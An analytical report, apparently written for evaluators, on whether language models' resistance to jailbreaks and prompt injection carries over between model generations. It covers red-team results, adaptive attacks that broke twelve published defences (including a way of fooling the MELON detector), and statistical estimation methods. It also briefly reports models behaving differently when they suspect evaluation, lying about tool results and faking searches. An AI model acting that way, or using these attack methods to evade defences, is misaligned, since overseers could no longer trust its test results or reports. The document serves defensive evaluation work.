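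Differences in safeguards can also make the comparison misleading. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without safeguards, but the version of Astra in the Gray Swan test had them enabled. If the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in that test lacked similar protection, part of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% came from the safeguards. The comparison would still be useful to customers, who get the model and its safeguards together, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model itself had changed.

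Some of the improvement may also come from refusing more legitimate requests. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of dangerous biology requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. OpenAI says that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. A fair comparison should therefore include refusal rates for harmless requests.

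### When the gap is too large to explain away

Some gaps seem too large for these problems to explain. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, a gap of 91.5 points. If the judge misreads at most one answer in ten on each model, it can shift each score by no more than 10 points and the gap by no more than 20. The judge would have to misread far more answers than that to explain the biology gap.

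This reasoning does not work for selection on success, which produced a 90-point gap between two equally vulnerable models in the first example. A large gap on replayed attacks needs other checks:

- Replay every attack that the attacker tried on the old model, including the failures. This removes the bias that comes from saving only successes, though an attacker that adapted to the old model may still have favoured attacks that suit it.
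- Add a model of about the same age as the predecessor that the attackers never targeted. If it also resists 90% of the attacks, the successor's high score is nothing special.
- Search for attacks on the successor and replay them on the predecessor. If only 2% of the 1,000 attacks in the first example worked on the new model, a search would find about 20. About 10% of those would work on the old model, while only 2% of the old model's 100 would work on the new one. With equally vulnerable models, both replay rates would be 10%.

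Whatever these checks show, the developer still needs a fresh search on each model by an attacker that is equally prepared for both.

It also helps to compare tests with different biases. The table below gives the share of attacks or scenarios in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each failed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks, high-risk biology | 94.2% | 2.7% | 35 |
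| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18 |
| Fixed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 41.0% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3 |

Astra did better on all four tests. The Gray Swan attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, before OpenAI had released either model, so that test is probably the least biased towards Astra, apart from the possible difference in safeguards. It also shows the smallest improvement. The tests cover different kinds of attack and count attempts differently, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, and the evidence that Astra is more robust is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of improvement.

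OpenAI also tested Astra with held-out attackers that adapt to each model's answers over several turns, which avoids the main problem with replay. Astra again did better than earlier models, but Mowshowitz notes that its worst-case score was still far from 100% and expects a determined attacker to succeed.

Old attacks usually favour the newer model, so a successor that does worse on them has almost certainly lost some protection, provided the judge and settings are the same. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks before each release to catch such lapses. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the models that followed GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted how readily those models refuse high-risk requests.

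## Does resistance to one attacker predict resistance to the next?

Before each release, OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against the new model, which tests it only against attacks the company already has. After release, people and programs will also attack it with other methods. It is hard for developers to test in advance whether those attacks will succeed, because an attacker is no longer new once a developer has trained or tested with it.

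### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra under different attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on indirect prompt injections from GPT-Red and from Gray Swan's competitions. Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's queries, and Astra resisted 99.79%. The Gray Swan test used 1,810 saved attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-use agents. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

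Astra improves on Sol by 3.56 points against GPT-Red and 18.5 points against Gray Swan's attacks, but the first gain is measured per query and the second per scenario, with 15 tries each. If each GPT-Red query independently had the average chance of success, 15 queries would break a scenario 44% of the time on Sol and 3% of the time on Astra. Gray Swan's attacks broke a smaller share of scenarios than that on Sol and a larger share on Astra, so this conversion doesn't reconcile the results.

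Astra does better than Sol on both tests, but its remaining risk looks very different in each. About one query in 480 succeeds against Astra in the GPT-Red test, while 15 attempts break about one scenario in 12 in Gray Swan's.

Astra was familiar with the kind of attack GPT-Red uses, because OpenAI had continued to train its models against an automated attacker of this kind. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, but they were fixed and could not adapt to either model. OpenAI may also have already seen some of them. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. If OpenAI similarly received data from the 2026 competitions, it may have trained Astra on attacks much like those in the test.

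OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test comes closer to using a new attacker. The attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training. The score for *n* attempts is the share of cases in which the model avoids giving harmful help in all *n*. This standard is strict because a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

OpenAI calls Astra's improvement on this test "promising evidence of robustness generalization", since the held-out attackers were quite different from those used in training. This is OpenAI's best evidence that resistance carries over to attackers a model wasn't trained against. But OpenAI built both sets of attackers, and the test covers only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker who plants text in a web page.

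| Test | Had Astra trained against this attacker? | Could the attacker adapt? | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injection, failures per query | Yes, or a close relative | Yes | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection, broken within 15 attempts | Possibly in part | No | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Held-out attackers, multi-turn jailbreaks | No | Yes | Worse than Astra | Better than earlier models |

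According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers to check Astra's improvements.

The previous release, Sol, shows that gains against one attacker don't always extend to another. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, the company's best model from four months earlier. But Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark at the time. That benchmark uses indirect injections, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but GPT-Red's success with indirect injections had also been falling from one model to the next. A forecast based on OpenAI's tests would have predicted a clear improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark, but there was almost none until Astra.

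### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises how developers usually test such defences. Many reuse a fixed set of attacks that worked on an earlier model, which is much like replaying a predecessor's jailbreaks on its successor. Others run a generic automated attack with a small budget.

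The defences fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds protective wording that its developers optimised against known attacks.
- Three train the model on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four add a separate detector that tries to block suspicious text: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
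- Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the outside text, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions as before.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with a loop in which the attacker proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the best to write the next batch. They ran the loop in four ways. One used gradients, which indicate how small changes to the text would affect the model's output. Another trained a language model as the attacker with reinforcement learning. A third used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks, and the fourth used people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the method they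 thought most likely to work.

MELON is the clearest example of what it means to adapt. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, it soon found a way to plant text that asked for the harmful action in the normal run and for a harmless summary if the model was only summarising. The second run then showed nothing suspicious, and the success rate rose to 95%.

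| Defence | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Evolutionary search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Evolutionary search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Evolutionary search | Above 90% |
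| PIGuard | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. Resistance to the fixed attacks therefore did almost nothing to predict resistance to an attacker who could adapt. Many defences had attack success rates close to zero, so the benchmark could not be used to rank them either.

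Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers checked every successful attack by hand. The attackers' very large budgets are a stronger objection. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure how much effort it took, so a 95% success rate does not mean that a casual attacker would succeed 95% of the time. They also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the tests followed each defence's original set-up. The study shows how misleading a test with old attacks can be, but the 12 defences are not successive versions of a commercial model, so it does not estimate how well the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic will resist attack.

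The results for the three training-based defences are the most relevant to GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues compare them with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed as soon as attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful protection only when the developer kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-5.6's training falls between these cases, because GPT-Red kept learning against other models but not against GPT-5.6. The PIPETTE study suggested that the variety of the attacks matters too.

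Nasr and colleagues add that developers should not treat the study's automated attacks as a target. Once a developer has tuned a defence until these attacks fail, their failure is weak evidence that it resists others. More generally, they hold that an experiment can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust.

People were the strongest attackers in the study. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did when attacking GPT-5.1. The two comparisons used different targets and pooled people's efforts differently, but the strongest known attacker had plausibly changed within a year. A model tested against the best attacker available at release may therefore face a stronger one later.

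### What people found, and which attacks carried over

The Gray Swan competition offers another way to see how resistance changes with the attacker. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed include up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They can be grouped by the model they broke, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or the open model Qwen3 VL, and each group can stand in for a different attacker.

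| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely work on a robust one. CAISI highlights the same asymmetry. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough for weaker models, while only an attack on some basic weakness in how models follow instructions can overcome strong safety training, and such an attack therefore works on many models.

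If the same holds between generations, we would learn little about a more robust successor from attacks on its weak predecessor. But a new attack that broke the successor would probably break the predecessor too. The successor would still be safer, and most of its remaining weaknesses would be ones the predecessor shared but nobody had found there. This is an extrapolation, since most pairs in the table come from different developers. The Claude Opus 4.5 collection also contains only 44 attacks, and participants could reuse a trick from one model on another, which inflates the transfer rates.

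The models' order in the competition largely held when the organisers replayed the attacks. Claude models were the most robust in both, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's position changed the most. It was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the replay Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) were more vulnerable than Gemini (45%). Some of this agreement is expected because the replayed attacks came from the same competition.

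Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, and participants kept finding ways to break even the most robust models. But the rate rose for several models after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective strategy and begun reusing it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp increases coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked across many scenarios.

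A few inventive people can make a large difference. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios, four of which each came from a single participant. An average over hundreds of attackers describes the past competition well, but a model's resistance next month may depend on what one of them thinks of. A new attack program can make a similar difference. People broke few scenarios on GPT-5.1, but that result did not predict how successful GPT-Red would be against the same model.

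### How Google tested and hardened Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the main tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains the attacker's text. The attacker tries to use this text to make Gemini send out private data from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, through another email or a calendar update.

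The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so one planted text has to work across many conversations. The score is the share of unseen conversations in which the best text succeeds. This differs from GPT-Red's rate per query and Gray Swan's rate per scenario. A high score means that an attacker could use the same email against many people.

Three attack methods compete to find the best text:

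1. In the actor-critic method, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements, using the target's estimated probability of sending the data.
2. Beam search starts with a plain request and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that raise this probability.
3. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only the target's replies. It judges each attempt by how close the reply came to the action the attacker wanted.

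In every setting, at least one method found a text that worked on a version of Gemini 2.0 without injection defences in more than 70% of 500 test conversations. TAP came close to 100% in nearly all settings. Google's public version had additional safeguards, so these figures apply only to the model without them.

Google trained the successor, Gemini 2.5, on attacks. It used a fourth method to rewrite successful attacks into thousands of variants in different styles and scenarios, then added these to the training data. Like Wallace and colleagues, Shi and colleagues doubt that a small collection of handwritten attacks can protect a model from unseen ones, so Google used automated methods and many variants.

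They conclude that this training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeable harm to its other abilities. In one example with a passport number, the undefended Gemini 2.0 often sent out the number, while Gemini 2.5 recognised the likely attack and warned the user. But they consider the training clearly insufficient on its own, because it improves resistance to known attacks and nobody can list all possible ones. They also found that defences that worked well against fixed attacks often failed when the attacks changed slightly, and Nasr and colleagues later found the same with the defences they tested. They recommend protecting every layer of the system around the model as well.

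The Gray Swan competition later tested Gemini 2.5 against attackers that Google had not designed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model there, so hardening against Google's own attackers had not made it robust against these. The hardening may still have helped, since Gemini 2.0 was not in the competition and might have done worse. The two tests also differed. Shi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the smaller Flash versions, and the competition included computer-use scenarios, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak.

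Shi and colleagues add that models better at following instructions are in some cases easier to hijack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Without training against attacks, a successor that improves on ordinary tasks could therefore be easier to attack than the model it replaces.

### Two inferences from "highly vulnerable"

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling its previous models "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red, then explaining that it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Readers can draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 from these two sentences.

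The pessimistic inference is that GPT-5.6 will look robust only until a stronger attacker arrives, as earlier models repeatedly have. GPT-5.5, for example, had a perfect score on OpenAI's Connectors test, but GPT-Red broke the model. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 defences, and it has a longer history in image classifiers. Attackers will also keep improving. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, according to Help Net Security, and others can build their own attackers.

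This argument rests on a short record for commercial models. GPT-5.1, which had the most striking failure rate, was not trained against strong automated attackers. The argument's conclusion is also too weak to be useful if it is only that some attack will work.

The optimistic inference is that the successor should be stronger because the attacks on older models became training data. GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red support this, especially on the fake chain-of-thought attack. Astra's results against held-out attackers are stronger evidence because those attackers hadn't helped train the model. Outside OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 improved after training on attacks, and Anthropic's models have steadily become harder to hijack.

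Resistance to old attacks is a weak predictor of resistance to new ones. Training on GPT-Red's attacks barely improved GPT-5.6's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, and training on fixed attacks did little to strengthen the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Tests may also overstate the resistance of the newest models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test would resist testers better than real attackers, though it is conjecture that this affects prompt injection.

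The two inferences can both be correct. Suppose an old attacker breaks 80 of 100 scenarios on the predecessor and 10 on the successor. A stronger attacker then appears, and there are at least two ways it could do:

| Attacker | Predecessor | Successor, if resistance carries over | Successor, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| New and stronger | 95 | 50 | 90 |

In the column where resistance carries over, the successor was much harder to break than its predecessor, but it still fell in half of all scenarios despite having looked robust. In the last column, training protected the successor only against the old attacker, so its resistance to that attacker does not predict resistance to a new one.

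Both patterns have occurred at OpenAI. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal rates, which resembles the last column. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's, which resembles the column before it, although Astra's safeguards may account for some of that difference. The asymmetry in the competition data also favours the optimist on the narrower question of which model is safer, because new attacks on a robust model tend to work even better on weaker ones.

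A successor may not keep its predecessor's resistance, though the pessimist and the optimist both assume it does. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance regress in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so a successor can become easier to break even if its attackers stay the same, as Gemma 3 did.

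## How much should the predecessor's rate count in estimating the successor's?

Suppose a developer attacked its old model 500 times and succeeded 420 times (84%), but has attacked its new model only 50 times and succeeded twice (4%). With so few attacks on the new model, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The developer has to decide how much to count the old results, which are more numerous but come from a different model.

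### Counting old data at a discount

Medical statisticians face the same choice when an earlier trial resembles a new one. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed giving the old data a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the analyst ignores the old data, at 0.1 ten old results count as much as one new result, and at 1 old and new results count equally.

The method is called the power prior because the weight appears as a power. If *p* is the attack success rate and *a* is the weight, then:

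belief about *p* ∝ (likelihood of the new results) × (likelihood of the old results)^*a* × (starting belief)

The likelihood is the probability of getting those results if the rate were *p*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For tests that either succeed or fail, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the calculation comes down to adding counts. If the analyst starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimate is:

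(1 + *s* + *a* × *s*₀) / (2 + *n* + *a* × *n*₀)

Here *s* of the *n* new attacks succeeded, and *s*₀ of the *n*₀ old ones. The 1 and the 2 come from the starting belief.

| Weight | Old tests that count | Estimated rate for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 44% |
| 1 | 500 | 77% |

Even a weight of 0.1 on the old data adds the equivalent of 50 old tests, 42 of them successes, to the 50 new tests, which had only 2 successes. A weight of 0.01 still adds 4.2 successes, more than twice as many as the developer saw on the new model.

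The 44% estimate also fits the new results poorly. If 44% of attacks worked on the successor, the chance of 2 or fewer successes in 50 would be about 1 in 5 billion. The estimate goes wrong because the power prior treats both sets of results as evidence about a single rate. A smaller weight reduces the influence of the old results, but they still pull the estimate towards 84%. More testing of the successor corrects this only slowly. If 20 of 500 attacks on it succeeded, a rate of 4%, a weight of 0.1 would still give an estimate of 11%.

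Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that when two studies differ in the system tested, the conditions or the period, combining them requires separate evidence that the result carries over. In the example, the developer would need evidence that the new model's rate is close to the old one's, which is what it wanted to find out.

### Choosing the weight

Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single weight for the old data. They reanalysed a 183-patient trial of the HIV drug zidovudine, using an earlier trial of 823 patients as the old data. They tried five settings for the weight, and the range of plausible effects for the drug excluded zero only in the setting where the old trial counted most, at an average weight of 0.53.

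*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes another option, which is to estimate the weight from how well the old and new data agree. In the example, the estimated weight would be almost zero. With a weight of 0.01, a developer would expect a rate of about 74% before testing the successor, and would give exactly 2 successes in 50 a chance of about 1 in 80,000. With a weight of 0, the chance is 1 in 51. But this method counts the old results only when they resemble the new ones, so the developer can't use them to detect a weakness that the new tests missed.

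Nobody has measured how much weight a predecessor's rate should get in estimating its successor's. In the closest study, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave a fixed set of 2,622 prompts to 79 models from 24 providers, then tried to predict each model's attack success rate from its answers to a few of them. One method combined the model's own score on those few prompts with a prediction based on other models that answered similarly. The best blend gave the model's own score a weight of 17% after one prompt and 84% after 50. With five prompts, the blend already predicted the model's rate better than the average rate of the same provider's other models did.

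If the developer in the example gave its 50 new tests a weight of 84% and the predecessor's rate a weight of 16%, it would get an estimate of about 17%, but it would be misusing those weights. Helm and colleagues learned them for predictions drawn from many similar models, and a single predecessor whose weaknesses the developer has since trained against is probably a worse guide.

Safety engineers sometimes use an old machine's record to assess its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues describe a deliberately cautious way to do this for software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. An assessor could assume only that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the predecessor's rate was 84%, however, this implies only that the successor's rate is at most 84%. The limit would be more useful for a robust predecessor, but the assumption can fail,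 as it did with Gemma 3, which was more vulnerable than its predecessor.

### Too few generations

A researcher might try to answer this question by collecting pairs of predecessor and successor models and measuring the correlation between their rates. The correlation would be 1 if the plotted pairs fell exactly on a rising line and 0 if the rates had no linear relationship.

Five generations of a model give only four pairs of predecessor and successor. With four pairs, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, because four unrelated points often fall close to a line by chance. Gemma's three pairs have a correlation of −0.83, short of the 0.997 needed with three pairs, so they don't show that weak models tend to have strong successors.

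If the true correlation were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 predecessor-successor pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. That would take 30 generations, or nearly five years at one release every two months. The researcher would also have to test every model against the same attacker under the conditions of Mitra's Gemma study. Pooling models from several companies would provide pairs sooner, but the correlation could then be high merely because some companies always train more carefully than others.

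Even a strong correlation between predecessors' and successors' rates would not determine how much weight a power prior should give the old results. If every successor's rate were a tenth of its predecessor's, the correlation would be perfect, but adding the old results to the new ones would still badly inflate the estimate of the successor's rate.

### Old rates as forecasts in ordinary use

OpenAI has tested how well a predecessor's rate forecasts its successor's, though on ordinary conversations rather than attacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as harassment and lying about tool results. The researchers tested the resulting rates, and GPT-5.2's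 own rates, as forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour after release.

The simulation did better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It beat the old rate in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the eleven where it changed more. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had predicted 198.

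The old rate was therefore a good forecast for categories where little changed, but a developer can't know in advance which ones those will be. The simulation also made large errors. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched. The true rate was 35.2, so GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer guess.

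Williams and colleagues also tried prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate in a comparable category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of those cases, about as well as chance, and the simulation did so in 12. Training against known attacks probably makes attack success rates even harder to forecast from old results.

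### What a clean result allows

Suppose the developer sets the old data aside, attacks the successor 300 times, and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit, so 3,000 attempts without a success would lower it to 0.1%.

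Adding the predecessor's results at a weight of 0.1 would raise the estimate to 12%, far above anything the 300 clean attempts allow.

An attacker who made 300 more tries, each with a 1% chance, would still succeed at least once 95% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attacks were rewordings of ten tricks, and all versions of a trick worked or failed together, the developer would effectively have run ten tests, and the limit would be about 26%. The PIPETTE study found that automated attackers often reuse one trick. Reliability engineers have the same problem with software that passes every test, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers cautious estimates that don't require independence.

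Whatever the number of attempts, the limit applies only to attacks of the kind the developer tried.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A released model may receive billions of prompts, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. The method accounts for the small chance that a prompt the model refuses today may still draw a harmful answer, which a count of successful attacks misses.

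The researchers estimate this chance, *q*, for every prompt in the test. They convert it to a score, −log(−log *q*), and take the ten highest scores. On this scale, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They extend the line to estimate the top score among many more prompts.

If each chance is written as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent to the same fraction of its previous value. In an invented example, the exponent goes from −5 to −3, a factor of 0.6, so the next two exponents are −1.8 and −1.08.

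| Number of prompts | Chance of harm for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−5, or 0.001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.8, or 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.08, or 8.3% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average prompt.

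The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, but note that real adversaries may.

The forecasts did much worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

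Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two causes besides random noise. The highest scores may curve away from the line, and the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. Prompts that use an attack invented after release would be an extreme case.

The shape of this curve differs from model to model, so a developer can't fit it to the predecessor and reuse that fit for the successor. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

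### Using old results to choose the tests

The predecessor's results are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating a rate. A developer that wrongly expects the successor to be weak in some area wastes some of its tests there, but one that gives the old results the wrong weight in its estimate gets a wrong rate and may not notice.

Suppose the predecessor was weak in scenarios that make up 10% of expected use and strong in the other 90%. The developer might make 200 of its 300 attempts against the successor in the weak area and 100 in the rest. If 20 attempts succeed in the weak area and none succeed elsewhere, the raw rate is 20 out of 300, or 6.7%. That overstates the rate in expected use because the developer tested the weak area more heavily. Weighting each area's success rate by its share of expected use gives 10% × 10% + 90% × 0%, or 1%. Williams and colleagues suggest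 the same kind of uneven sampling and correction for finding rare failures in ordinary use.

All 100 attempts elsewhere failed, but the true success rate there could still be as high as about 3%, so the overall rate could be several times the corrected estimate. Only those attempts could reveal a weakness that the predecessor did not have.

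## What can a developer conclude before deployment, and what must be tested anew?

Developers cannot repeat every test for every release, so they have to decide which of the predecessor's results they can still rely on. That depends on how much they changed between the two models.

### Three kinds of successor

In a minor update, the smallest kind of change, the developer trains the old model a little further or changes only the product around it. Attacks that worked on the old version probably still work, and the developer should assume so until a replay shows otherwise. Results about what the model can do also carry over fairly well, and OpenAI relied on earlier results when it skipped one capability test for the August versions of GPT-5.6. Results about what the model resists are less dependable. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm results changed greatly between two updates a month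 apart.

Retraining is a bigger change, even if the developer keeps the same architecture and uses similar data. The old attacks still make a useful test set, and the predecessor's weak areas show where to search hardest, but the attack success rates measured on the predecessor no longer apply. Models from one family can differ a lot even when they come out within weeks of each other. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for GPT-6 Astra and for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then gave all three the fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often each refused.

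| Topic of the prompts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

A developer that tested only Astra and assumed the other models were similar would have missed that about a quarter of the high-risk biology prompts worked on Luna. The models' ranking also changes with the topic, since Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol on biology but better on cybersecurity.

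The predecessor's results are least useful when the successor has new pretraining, new kinds of input or new tools. The developer can still reuse its testing methods, and it should expect general weaknesses such as role confusion to persist. But if the predecessor never read email, its test results don't cover attacks hidden in email.

A release can belong to more than one of these groups. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work continuously across email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI had already tested the model, but dots read new messages on their own and so encounter more text from strangers. OpenAI therefore ran new attacks on dots, using both GPT-Red and human testers. The safe rule is to test for the largest change in the release, whichever part of the system it affects.

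### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | If the attacks succeed | If the attacks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the predecessor, successor untested | The successor may share the weakness, so test there first | The successor may still be weak |
| Old attacks replayed on the successor | The old weakness remains | Those attacks no longer work, but new ones may |
| Same attacker searches again | The successor is vulnerable to this attacker at this budget | The successor is hard to break for this attacker as it stands |
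| Attacker retrained on the successor | At least some of the resistance was temporary | The resistance lasts when this attacker adapts |
| Held-out or outside attacker | The resistance has gaps outside the training attacks | The resistance extends to at least one unfamiliar attacker |
| Test of the full product | Users face this risk in this configuration | This configuration held, but the model alone might not |

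Successful attacks are stronger evidence than failed ones in every row, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was too weak or stopped too soon.

OpenAI's tests of dots show how much a developer can conclude when no attack succeeds. OpenAI gave an internal version of GPT-Red the agents' tool descriptions and their confirmation policy, the rules on when they must ask the user before acting. In one test, each of 100 simulations sent a dot 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the other test, GPT-Red kept refining a single email in response to the agent's behaviour. It never succeeded in 100 runs, which totalled 2,638 attempts.

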